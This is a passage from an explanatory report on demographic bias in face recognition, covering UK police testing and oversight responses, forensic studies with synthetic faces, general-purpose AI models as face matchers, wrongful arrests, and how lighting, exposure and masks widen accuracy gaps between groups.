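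The threshold police use determines which of these results matters to the public. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's test, TPIR was that high at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, but only 92% at 0.9. Police therefore seem to use a threshold at which the gaps in false positives appear. Raising it to 0.9 would have removed every false positive in the test, but the software would have missed about eight people in a hundred instead of one, so investigators who want leads have a reason to prefer the lower setting.

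Operational searches are also harder than the test, which used mostly sharp, well-posed photographs. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the one tested, which makes false matches more likely unless the software adjusts its scores for database size. The laboratory notes that image quality also shifts the scores, so police may need different thresholds for images of different quality.

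In a search of this kind, a false match can make someone in the database a suspect. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if searches followed the ethnic and sex profile of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, White men would be 29% of the people wrongly ranked first, although they are 69% of the arrests used in the calculation. Asian men would be 27%, against 7% of arrests, and Black women 9%, against 1%. The skew was smaller without a threshold, when White men would be 47% of those wrongly ranked first. The laboratory also notes that the mix of people police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm.

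### How the government and the inspectors responded

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025 and said the problem arose in "a limited set of circumstances". Police chiefs reissued their training and guidance on checking matches by eye. On 5 December the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said it had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

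The government had already bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia for a new national matching service, and planned to test it in operation early in 2026. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's Idemia test reports that the algorithm can search with high accuracy at settings where there is "no significant demographic variation in performance", but it gives no error rates. In a test of a few hundred people, a gap can be real without being statistically significant. With the Cognitec software at 0.85, Black women had an FPIR of 1.2%, compared with 0% for Black men and both White groups, and the laboratory judged the variation too small to be significant.

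The Home Office also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how police use these searches. The inspectorate had earlier told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

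HMICFRS published its findings in November 2026. According to CaraComp's summary, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough further checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. They also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

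The findings on checks and records weaken the Home Office's main assurance, that human review protects the public from the algorithm's errors. The 74% is hard to interpret because it combines correct and incorrect possible matches. Without complete records, nobody can work out how often officers followed up a wrong match, or whether that happened more often to some groups.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by, after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks. On 4 November 2026 the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

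### Passport photographs and CCTV

The British volunteers' faces had about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a whole face on CCTV may be a few dozen pixels wide. Few image collections contain such low-resolution pictures of many people from every group, so Geradts (2026) used computer-generated people in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*.

Zeno Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, defined 18 ancestry groups and varied gender, age, hair, glasses and skin tone within each. An image generator produced a passport photograph for every description, and a second AI model rejected photographs that did not match their descriptions. After he removed people who looked too much like someone else in the set, 4,991 remained. Image-editing software then put each person in 13 everyday scenes, such as a street or a shop. He degraded copies of these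 pictures to resemble CCTV stills with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated video from six types of camera.

He ran 689,484 comparisons through eight face recognition systems. One was a commercial system in forensic use, which he calls System C, and the others were open-source networks, including versions of ArcFace and AdaFace. Pairs of images showing different people always matched in ancestry and gender. For each type of image, he set one threshold that gave an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

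The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On CCTV stills and video, people of South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean ancestry had two to three times the average false match rate, while European faces had almost no false matches. The order of the groups was largely the same across systems, and 15 of the 18 groups deviated from the average in the same direction in all seven systems that had complete results. System C also missed 17% of genuine matches on CCTV stills and 44% on video.

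The passport result seems to contradict NIST, which finds large gaps in false match rates between groups on high-quality portraits. Two differences between the studies may explain this. NIST's threshold is about thirty times stricter, and the gaps grow as the threshold gets stricter. Geradts had also removed people whose passport photographs were too similar to someone else's, and such pairs are the most likely to produce false matches. His passport result is therefore weak evidence that border gates treat all groups alike.

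#### What the gap does to forensic evidence

Forensic laboratories often report a likelihood ratio instead of a yes or no. A ratio of 1,000 means the similarity score should be 1,000 times as likely if the two pictures show the same person as if they show different people. Laboratories calculate the ratio from the score with a calibration formula, which they fit to pairs of pictures already known to be matches or non-matches.

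Geradts fitted one calibration to all groups. Relative to the average group, the resulting likelihood ratios were about twice as high as they should have been for Indonesian faces and about two and a half times too low for Northern European faces. Evidence against an Indonesian suspect would therefore look stronger than it was. The usual accuracy summary does not reveal this error because it pools all groups. Fitting a separate calibration to each group did not improve overall accuracy, and using these calibrations in court would require someone to establish the suspect's ancestry first.

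#### Whether image quality explains it

The differences between groups were clearer in poor images, but image quality explained little of them. In Geradts's statistical model of the non-mated scores, ancestry shifted the scores by 0.42 standard deviations before any correction. After he corrected for image quality, gender, age, glasses, headwear and facial hair, the shift was 0.35, about a sixth less. Adding image quality to the calibration made one recogniser's likelihood ratios on video much more accurate but did not change the gap between groups.

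This is good evidence that general image quality is not the main cause, though a single quality score may miss specific properties such as the brightness of the face. The remaining 0.35 cannot all be attributed to the recognisers, because the image generator also made some groups more uniform than others, and people who look alike produce more false matches in any system. With one generator, Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, against 26% of the Northern European ones.

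#### Checks on real faces

Geradts therefore repeated the tests on photographs of real people. He used BFW, a sample of 1,000 people per group from RFW, and FairFace, a collection of 65,351 adult faces in seven race categories. FairFace does not label identities, so he could measure only false matches on it. He tested System C only on FairFace, and the BFW and RFW figures below are averages over six open-source recognisers. A value of 1 is the median group's FMR for FairFace and the average FMR for the other two datasets.

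| Group | FairFace | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian (East Asian in FairFace) | 1.2 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White or Caucasian | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the fewest false matches in all three sets. The ranking of the other groups varied more. Black faces had fewer false matches than average in BFW but the most in RFW, which may reflect how each collection chose its people and pairs as much as any property of the recognisers. The spread of likelihood ratios between groups was about as large on BFW as on the synthetic faces, and about a third as large on RFW.

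When a second image generator made faces from 1,008 of the same descriptions, the spread was roughly half as large. Geradts concludes that synthetic faces show which groups a system disadvantages but not by how much, and that any such test also needs real faces. He also adjusted each score against a reference set of faces, which narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

At its default setting, System C found no face in 22% of the images, mostly CCTV stills and video with small faces. Changing the setting cut this to 3.3%. This matters for reading any vendor's test, because a tester who kept the default and counted only completed comparisons would have dropped many of the images on which the groups differ most.

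### General-purpose AI models as face matchers

The systems above were all built to compare faces. In March 2026, Öztürk and colleagues examined whether AI models that accept both images and text show the same bias when used for this task. They tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and dropped one because it gave only two different scores.

FaceLLM-8B, the only model tested that was specialised for faces, performed best. Its equal error rate was 5.1% on IJB-C, a collection of stills and video frames, where it could average its scores over many pictures of the same person. The next best model had a rate of 8.5%, and the two weakest were above 30%. On RFW, which has far fewer pictures per person, FaceLLM-8B's rate was 29.5%.

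The groups with the highest error rates differed between test sets. On IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest equal error rate on Caucasian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. On RFW, all eight did worst on African faces. FaceLLM-8B's equal error rate there was 35% for African faces and 21% for Asian faces. These equal error rates use a separate threshold for each group. With a single threshold for all groups, FaceLLM-8B's false match rate on RFW was about 13% for the best group and 60% for the worst.

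Genders were compared only on IJB-C, where the differences were mostly smaller than those between ethnic groups. The matchers are too inaccurate for police forces or banks to use. They are also slow. Testing one model on a sample of 10,000 IJB-C comparisons took about 20 days on a high-end graphics processor. The models are small by the standards of 2026, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

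### Wrongful arrests

By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over a theft of watches from a shop, and in 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. All three are Black. The true number may be higher, because defendants may never learn that police ran a search. These cases can't give an error rate for any group, because there are too few of them and the number of searches per group is poorly known. They do show that officers who check a match do not always catch an error before making an arrest.

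### The industry's reply

Companies that sell the technology respond that the best algorithms show very small differences between demographic groups. In 2022 the Security Industry Association, a US trade body, cited NIST data in which the accuracy of the 20 best algorithms ranged only from 99.7% to 99.8% across Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

The figure is plausible for the error it measures, which is failing to match two images of the same person. Software that misses only two or three such pairs in a thousand has little room for a gap between groups. But the figure doesn't cover false matches, where the gap can be much larger. In the Cognitec test, the software found the right person almost every time for every group when no threshold was set. At a threshold of 0.8, its true positive identification rate (TPIR) was between 98.7% and 99.4% for the three ethnic groups,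 differences that a vendor could fairly have described as very small. At the same threshold, its false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for White subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

The industry has a narrower case on false matches. In 2019 NIST found some search algorithms with no detectable difference between demographic groups, and the Idemia software may be another. Even the Cognitec software made no false positives at a threshold of 0.9. These results hold for particular products at particular settings, mostly with good photographs, and do not show that better algorithms are generally fairer. The system with the 358-fold gap was the top performer of its time. In Geradts's tests, the newest recogniser was the most accurate on CCTV stills but had the widest gap in likelihood ratios between groups on video.

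## Lighting and the brightness of the face

Exposure is the amount of light a camera's sensor gathers for a picture. Because poor exposure of dark or fair skin causes false non-matches, part of the gap between groups may arise at the camera rather than in the recogniser. An operator could close that part with better lighting. Engineers could also try to train a network to ignore brightness.

### How exposure removes detail

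A digital photograph usually stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose a well-exposed face has a forehead at 200, a cheek at 180 and a shadow beside the nose at 120. Ignoring the way real cameras compress bright tones, twice as much light would give values of 400, 360 and 240. The file cannot store a number above 255, so the forehead and the cheek both become 255 and the difference between them is lost. With a quarter of the original light, the values are 50, 45 and 30. These are still distinct, but the range from brightest to darkest has shrunk from 80 levels to 20, and the sensor's random noise hides more of the remaining differences.

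According to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), a badly exposed face stays low in contrast even after someone corrects its brightness, and some of its contours may be lost.

Brightness is also an unreliable guide to exposure, because a face can look dark in a photograph when the light is poor or when the person has dark skin. Busch, Kibler and colleagues (2026), in *A Skin Tone Annotated Face Image Dataset for Studying Demographic Variability*, photographed 80 people in a studio at five exposures, from a quarter of the normal light to four times as much, and measured their skin with a colorimeter. Software estimates of skin tone from the photographs could be far from the colorimeter readings, especially when the exposure was wrong.

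### Why the pair matters

A recogniser compares two photographs, so the brightness of both matters. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, studied pairs of photographs from a set of 127,319 MORPH mugshots. They used software to divide each face into regions and kept only the skin of the forehead and cheeks. This excluded the nose, which often shines, and everything below it, where men may have beards. They defined a face's brightness as the average grey level of the remaining pixels, from 0 to 255.

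African-American men averaged 139 on this scale, African-American women 144, Caucasian men 188 and Caucasian women 191. Wu and colleagues sorted all the images into five classes. The darkest 5% were "strongly under-exposed", the next 10% "under-exposed", the middle 70% "middle-exposed", the next 10% "over-exposed" and the brightest 5% "strongly over-exposed". Because the classes pool everyone, the labels reflect skin tone as well as exposure, and a correctly exposed photograph of a very dark-skinned person can fall into an "under-exposed" class.

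They tested a network trained with ArcFace and an unnamed commercial matcher. For each matcher, they applied one threshold to everyone, set so that Caucasian men had an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The table gives false matches per 100,000 comparisons between different people in the same group. "Both extreme" means two strongly over-exposed images for Caucasian people and two strongly under-exposed images for African-American people, because few photographs of Caucasian people are strongly under-exposed and few of African-American people are strongly over-exposed.

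| Group | Matcher | Both middle | Both extreme | One under-exposed, one over-exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | ArcFace | 9.6 | 25.5 | 5.2 |
| Caucasian men | Commercial | 9.6 | 16.6 | 1.9 |
| Caucasian women | ArcFace | 35.9 | 101.4 | too few pairs |
| Caucasian women | Commercial | 52.8 | 92.1 | too few pairs |
| African-American men | ArcFace | 37.4 | 46.2 | 16.8 |
| African-American men | Commercial | 3.4 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
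| African-American women | ArcFace | 327 | 519 | 136 |
| African-American women | Commercial | 26.3 | 28.5 | 12.9 |

Two strangers look more alike to a recogniser when both photographs are too dark or both are too bright. In one example, two people had a similarity score of 0.005 in well-exposed photographs and 0.339 in under-exposed ones. The likely reason is that poor exposure wipes out the details that distinguish them. Wu and colleagues checked this by measuring how much brightness varies within a face:

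BIM = Σ |B_i − B̄| · P(B_i)

BIM stands for brightness information metric. B_i is a brightness level, P(B_i) is the share of the face's skin pixels at that level, and B̄ is the face's average brightness. A patch of uniform brightness has a BIM of 0. Images of African-American men had an average BIM of 35.0 in the middle exposure class and 24.5 in the strongly under-exposed class. Images of Caucasian women averaged 36.0 in the middle class and 26.4 in the strongly over-exposed class. In both cases, brightness variation was more than a quarter lower than in the middle class, and the false match rate was higher.

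When one photograph is dark and the other bright, the score between strangers falls, which makes false matches rarer, but the score between two photographs of the same person falls even further. For African-American men, the group with the most data, mated scores dropped both when the two images differed strongly in brightness and when both were too dark or too bright. At a fixed threshold, either condition produces more false non-matches. Wu and colleagues show this as a shift in the score distributions and do not give FNMRs by class, but they report that the d-prime between this group's mated and non-mated scores (higher is better) was 9.9 for middle-exposed pairs and 8.9 for strongly under-exposed ones.

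### How much of the false match gap is due to brightness

The effect of brightness within a group is much smaller than the difference between groups. With ArcFace, the FMR for pairs with extreme exposure was 1.2 to 2.8 times as high as for middle-exposed pairs, depending on the group. Among middle-exposed pairs, African-American women's FMR was 34 times that of Caucasian men.

Better exposure also probably would not lower African-American women's FMR at all. Their average FMR over all pairs, with each class weighted by its number of pairs, is about 327 per 100,000, the same as for middle-exposed pairs alone. Pairs that are dark together produce more false matches and pairs that differ in brightness produce fewer, and the two effects roughly cancel out. For Caucasian men, the FMR is 10 over all pairs and 9.6 for middle-exposed pairs. If every photograph of both groups had been in the middle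 class, the ratio between the groups would have stayed at about 33 or 34. The middle class is wide, from about 116 to 199, so more precise control of the light might do somewhat better.

The choice of recogniser mattered more. With the commercial matcher, African-American women's FMR for middle-exposed pairs was only 2.7 times that of Caucasian men, and African-American men's was about a third of Caucasian men's. Wu and colleagues could not explain this because they did not know what data the company had used to train or develop the product. Both matchers compared the same photographs, so the difference between 34 times and 2.7 times cannot come from the lighting.

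Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, filtered VGGFace2, a large web collection of celebrity pictures. They kept only good-quality photographs in which the person faces forward and the face is neither very dark nor very bright, and compared this set with a random sample of the same size from the collection. For each set, they chose the threshold that gave White men an FMR of 1 in 10,000. In the filtered set, the FMR was 40% lower for Asian women, 30% lower for Asian men and 15% lower for Black men, but only 4% lower for Black women. The filter also removed tilted heads and blurred images, so lighting may account for only part of these reductions. The results fit Geradts's finding that image quality explains little of the effect of ancestry on non-mated scores.

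### Balancing the brightness of mugshots

The case for lighting is stronger for mated pairs. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) used women's mugshots from MORPH, leaving out men to avoid complications from beards. It compared 33,470 mated pairs of Caucasian women with 82,572 of African American women. An ArcFace-type network gave the Caucasian pairs an average similarity of about 0.72 and the African American pairs about 0.76. The d-prime between the two sets of scores was about 0.52, where 0 would mean no gap. The Caucasian women had the lower scores, so at any shared threshold they would tend to have more false non-matches.

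Pangelinan and colleagues then used three methods to choose subsets of these pairs in which the two groups had more similar lighting, and measured the gap again.

They measured the brightness of each photograph as the median grey level of the face skin, and calculated the difference between the two photographs in a pair. For each Caucasian pair they looked for an African American pair with the same difference, and then kept the pairs with the smallest differences. A pair of dark images could be matched with a pair of bright ones, because only the difference counted.

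They plotted the number of skin pixels at each brightness level, smoothed the curve, and counted its peaks, ignoring any less than half as high as the tallest. A curve with one peak usually meant a poorly lit face, and a curve with several usually meant a well-lit one. They then excluded every pair that contained a single-peaked image, drew equal numbers of the remaining pairs from each group, and averaged the results over ten random draws.

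**Overlap of the brightness distributions.** They again excluded single-peaked images. For each remaining Caucasian pair, they looked for an African American pair whose two photographs had similar brightness curves. They measured similarity as the area two curves share divided by the total area they cover together, so identical curves score 1.

| Balancing method | Pairs per group | Change in d-prime between groups | Rise in mean score, Caucasian | Rise in mean score, African American |
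|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in median brightness | 10,000 | −24.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Difference in median brightness | 1,000 | −46.8% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Shape: all pairs without a single-peaked image | 5,000 | −39.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Shape: as above, with at least one image of three or more peaks | 3,000 | −57.6% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| Overlap of distributions | 4,000 | −32.7% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Overlap of distributions | 1,000 | −30.6% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

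Every method narrowed the gap and raised both groups' scores. Balancing by overlap raised the scores most but did not narrow the gap most, because African American women's scores also rose substantially. Stricter matching did not narrow the gap further, since d-prime fell about as much for the best 1,000 pairs as for the best 4,000.

#### Why over-exposure lowered the Caucasian scores

Single-peaked images differed in brightness between the two groups. Among Caucasian women, the peak was mostly between 240 and 255, which is nearly white, and in 40% of their single-peaked images at least a quarter of the skin pixels were above 240. Among African American women, the peak could also lie between 30 and 90. The median brightness of single-peaked images was 196 for Caucasian women and 118 for African American women. For images with three or more peaks, the medians were 179 and 137, respectively.

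Skin that looks nearly white in a photograph shows almost no detail, so two washed-out photographs of the same woman give the network less to match. Both images were single-peaked in 29% of the Caucasian pairs and 17% of the African American pairs. Removing such images therefore helped Caucasian women about three times as much as it helped African American women, and the gap shrank because Caucasian women had started behind. In this collection, fair skin under too much light was a larger problem for mated pairs than dark skin in dim pictures, which is the usual concern in public discussion of lighting.

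#### What the balancing can show

Pangelinan and colleagues selected pairs from an existing collection without changing the recogniser or any photograph. Their best result used 3,000 of the 33,470 Caucasian pairs, about 9%, but a police force cannot discard nine-tenths of its comparisons. The practical claim, that the gap would have been smaller if all mugshots had been lit like the selected ones, goes beyond the evidence. Two mugshots with almost the same brightness may also come from the same camera or from dates close together, and either would raise the score for reasons other than light.

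The 46.8% reduction is uncertain. Assuming the 1,000 pairs per group are independent, the standard error of d-prime is about 0.045, so the measured value of 0.28 is compatible with a true value of about 0.19 to 0.36, or a reduction of 30% to 64%. Between the 5,000 most evenly lit pairs and the best 1,000, the gap in mean scores narrowed from 0.027 to 0.021. Four-fifths of that narrowing came from a lower African American average, which is not how an operator would want to close the gap.

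Pangelinan and colleagues also conclude that better lighting would reduce the FNMR. This is likely, since the scores rose, but they report only d-prime and mean scores, not FNMRs at a threshold.

Finally, the study has no non-mated pairs, so it cannot measure false matches, where the gap between these two groups of women is widest. In Wu and colleagues' test on the same collection, with a similar network and middle-exposed pairs, African-American women had nine times as many false matches as Caucasian women. Lighting every mugshot perfectly could narrow the two groups' gap in false non-matches and leave the ninefold gap in false matches unchanged.

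### Adjusting the exposure when the picture is taken

Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person until the brightness of the face falls within a target range. They compared brightness bands 40 levels wide and found that faces between 160 and 205 had the most variation within the face and generally the best separation between mated and non-mated scores. About 62% of Caucasian men's images and 59% of Caucasian women's were already in that range, compared with 24% for African-American men and 28% for African-American women. Iris scanners already control their own illumination and check the image before accepting it.

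The gain within the middle range is small, however. For African-American women, d-prime between mated and non-mated scores was 8.36 in the 145–185 brightness band and 8.51 in the 180–220 band. Passport rules may also be an obstacle, because they require photographs to "show skin tones naturally", and a very dark face lit to a brightness of 180 might not.

Tests with live cameras support the idea that image capture matters. Sirotin (2021), whose laboratory in Maryland tests commercial systems for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reported that mated scores varied with demographic traits in at least 43% of 148 systems. People with lighter faces had higher scores, which he linked to the camera sensor, and he suggested adjusting the lighting. In MORPH, by contrast, African American women scored higher. The results would differ in this way if some cameras washed out fair skin and others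 under-exposed dark skin. Sirotin (2022) reported that the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the median system missed its target for volunteers with darker skin.

Phones and other consumer cameras commonly detect a face and set the exposure to suit it. According to *Toward Fair and Accurate Camera Testing* (Borek, Limbocker and Monk, 2026), the charts that manufacturers have traditionally used to test cameras contain few skin tones and cannot test this feature, because the camera finds no face in their plain patches of colour.

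DHS tested the face-matching units of the TSA, the US airport security agency, with more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024. Taking the picture and matching it each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant variation by race or skin tone, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). In a prototype for another TSA programme, the face-detection software worked only 88% to 97% of the time, and less often for volunteers with darker skin, so DHS added a button for taking the picture by hand, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

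#### When the brightness check is itself biased

Adjusting exposure automatically requires a measure of whether it is right, and the obvious measures depend on skin tone. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, examined every measure in ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for the quality of face images. Most gave similar scores across skin tones, but two, average brightness and dynamic range (how widely the brightness values spread), gave lower scores to darker skin. A passport office that relied on these two could reject good photographs of dark-skinned applicants.

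The same team proposed judging exposure from the sclera, the white of the eye, which has a similar colour in everyone. In *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) artificially lightened and darkened studio portraits of 57 people with lighter skin and 17 with darker skin. They measured under-exposure as the share of pixels with brightness values from 0 to 25, and over-exposure as the share from 247 to 255. These measures predicted recognition errors about as well on the sclera as on the skin, although skin was slightly better for over-exposure.

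The sclera also varied less between people. The researchers compared the brightness curves of one light-skinned and one dark-skinned subject, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves with no overlap. In over-exposed images, the distance was 0.97 for the skin and 0.19 for the sclera. In under-exposed images, it was 0.87 for the skin and 0.54 for the sclera, a smaller advantage. The idea is promising but has had little testing, since the study included only 17 darker-skinned people and simulated the exposure. A small or distant face may also have too few sclera pixels to measure.

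Busch and colleagues caution that they used identical exposure settings for all 80 people, although the best setting may differ with skin tone. A lower quality score for dark skin in their images could therefore reflect a bad setting rather than a biased algorithm.

### Changing brightness and colour during training

Police cannot re-photograph a suspect seen on CCTV, so the alternative is to make the recogniser less sensitive to light. Photometric augmentation changes the pixel values of training images without moving anything in them. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) lists brightness, contrast, colour and illumination as the properties it alters. In face recognition, the training program might multiply a photograph's pixel values by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, stretch or flatten the contrast, shift the hue, or convert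 the picture to greyscale. The identity label stays the same, so the loss pulls the dark and bright copies towards the same centre, and the network learns to give them similar embeddings.

If this works, two photographs of one person in different light should score higher, and false non-matches should fall. False matches could rise, however, because differences in lighting currently help lower the scores between strangers, and a network that ignores brightness would lose that help. Augmentation also cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, so washed-out photographs of two strangers would probably still look too similar.

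The evidence is strongest for greyscale training, and it suggests that colour contributes little to the gap. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 3.9 million photographs in colour and again on the same photographs in greyscale. On colour test images, a 101-layer network averaged 97.45% accuracy after colour training and 97.48% after greyscale training. An 18-layer network lost about a quarter of a percentage point without colour. The researchers also calculated the average skin colour in ten images of each of 200 people. It was little better than chance for telling which images showed the same person, because the lighting in web photographs varies too much.

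Popular training sets already contain some grey pictures by accident. Bhatta and colleagues found that only 6% to 8% of the images in three such sets were grey, but 34% to 60% of the people had at least one grey image.

They also compared four groups of people in MORPH, using one academic and one commercial matcher. Each pair of photographs received nearly the same score in grey as in colour, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the academic matcher and 0.96 for the commercial one. Switching to grey neither helped nor hurt any group, and the differences between groups remained. This test used a network trained on colour images, and the paper gives no error rates by group for the networks trained on grey ones.

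Greyscale images still contain brightness, though. When Bhatta and colleagues stored images as hue, saturation and brightness, the first layer of the network relied mostly on the brightness channel. An over-exposed forehead is just as white in a grey picture, so greyscale training does not fix the problem that Wu and colleagues measured.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a face recogniser with and without brightness and contrast augmentation and compared the gaps between demographic groups. *IndicFairFace* (2026) comes closest. It doubled a balanced set of 7,200 Indian faces by making mild changes to hue and brightness, and cites earlier work in which such changes improved fairness across skin tones. But the set is meant for models that link images with text, not for face recognition. Among other recent attempts to narrow the gaps, *DenseFace* (2026) changes how the system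 compares embeddings, and Linghu and colleagues change the training loss.

Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by training one network design twice on the same photographs, with and without the brightness changes, and reporting each group's FMR and FNMR at one shared threshold. They would need separate figures for pairs in similar light and pairs in different light, because the MORPH results suggest that the augmentation could reduce false non-matches but add false matches among pairs in different light.

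## Masks and other coverings in the photograph

A mask, scarf or sunglasses hide one part of the face completely, while poor light blurs detail across the whole face. Researchers call anything that hides part of the face an occlusion. Occlusions lower accuracy for everyone, and they can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when each group loses the same amount of information.

### What a covering does to the scores

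If a person wears a surgical mask in one of two photographs, the network can use only the eyes, brows and forehead from that photograph. A network trained without masked faces also processes the fabric as if it were skin. Both effects move the embedding away from that of the bare face, so the similarity score between the two photographs falls and false non-matches rise.

For the invented groups A and B from the first section, mated scores average 0.65 and 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.35. Without masks, the system wrongly rejects 0.13% of mated pairs in group A and 0.02% in group B. If a mask lowers every mated score by 0.20, the FNMR rises to 15.9% for group A and 6.7% for group B. The gap grows from about 0.1 to 9 percentage points, even though the mask lowers scores equally in both groups. The ratio of the two FNMRs falls from about 6 to 2.4.

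Non-mated scores depend on whether one or both photographs show a mask. If only one does, the two strangers have less in common, and their score usually falls a little. If both do, the photographs share a large, similar-looking object in the middle of the face, which probably makes their embeddings more similar. If that raised group A's non-mated scores by 0.08 on average, its FMR would go from 1 in 11,300 to about 1 in 340.

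### NIST's tests with digital masks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST measured how masks affect face recognition. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of a million people. They digitally added masks to photographs of travellers at the US border and compared these with unmasked portraits from applications for immigration benefits. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of pairs showing the same person when neither photograph had a mask, and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid some 70% of the face. Other algorithms that missed fewer than 1% of unmasked pairs missed between 20% and 50% of masked pairs.

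In November the same team added 65 newer algorithms in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). The table gives the factor by which each mask multiplied the median algorithm's FNMR.

| Top edge of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms submitted since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 | 6 |
| Typical position on the nose | 25 | 20 |
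| Near the eyes | 36 | 30 |

Wide masks caused more false non-matches than round ones, and for many algorithms black and red masks caused more than light-blue and white ones. NIST could not explain the effect of colour. Some companies had cut their error rates on masked faces tenfold within months. The best algorithms now missed 2.4% to 5% of masked pairs, about the same share as the best algorithms had missed on unmasked faces in mid-2017.

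When one photograph showed a masked face, the FMR usually fell, by less than a factor of two. When both did, it was 10 to 100 times higher at the same threshold for most algorithms, though many had fewer false non-matches than with a single mask. Both faces are masked when, for example, an airport compares photographs of a passenger wearing a mask at check-in and at the gate. Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept a nearly constant FMR whichever photographs had masks. Ngan and colleagues suggest that software could achieve this by detecting masks, comparing whole faces when neither photograph has one, and otherwise comparing only the region around the eyes.

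Neither report gives results by demographic group. NIST postponed that analysis until developers had submitted more algorithms that could handle masks. The tests continued, with 263 submissions according to *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by the vendor Neurotechnology. But *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) lists NIST's reports on face software up to August 2025 and includes no separate report on masks and demographic groups.

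Adding a mask digitally also doesn't reproduce the effect a real mask can have on the camera's exposure. Ngan and colleagues point out that many cameras adjust their exposure to the scene, so a black mask could cause the skin around the eyes to be over-exposed, and a white one could cause it to be under-exposed. On dark skin, which already reflects less light, a white mask would then remove detail from the only part of the face still visible.

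### Volunteers in real masks

The DHS science and technology directorate tested commercial face recognition systems on masked volunteers at its 2020 annual trial in Maryland (DHS S&T, 2020). The 582 volunteers used six commercial camera systems with and without their own masks. The trial covered 60 systems, presumably combinations of these cameras with different matching software. A system met the standard if it both captured a usable picture and matched it for 95% of volunteers.

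Without masks, 32 of the 60 systems met the standard for white volunteers and 22 met it for Black volunteers (AFCEA, *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition*, 2021), and the best systems had no failures in any group. With masks, the median system's success rate fell from 93% to 77%, and no system reached 95% for Black volunteers (Biometric Update, *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races*, 2021). The top systems still reached 95% for white volunteers (ID Tech, *Biometric Technology Rally Testing Showed Racial Bias Worsened by Face Masks*, 2021).

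These reports come from a conference talk and give only how many systems passed, not their success rates by race. A pass mark can make a small difference look large, since a system that succeeds with 95.2% of one group and 94.8% of another passes for one and fails for the other. The direction of the difference is still informative, because the best systems had shown no gap on bare faces.

Sirotin, who directed the tests, said that errors on darker-skinned volunteers arose both in taking the picture and in matching it, and that a bright white mask against dark skin disturbs the contrast around the face. In a trial a year later that concentrated on masks, photo capture caused three-quarters of all errors across 50 combinations of camera and software, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*.

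### Glasses and head coverings

A newer test shows that a covering can make a system fail before it compares any faces. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers use two photo kiosks already in limited service. The first kiosk failed to capture 2 people and the second failed to capture 44, or 7%. The second kiosk failed to capture 24% of the 79 people who wore a head covering and 4.6% of everyone else. It also failed to capture 15% of people with glasses and 3.3% of people without.

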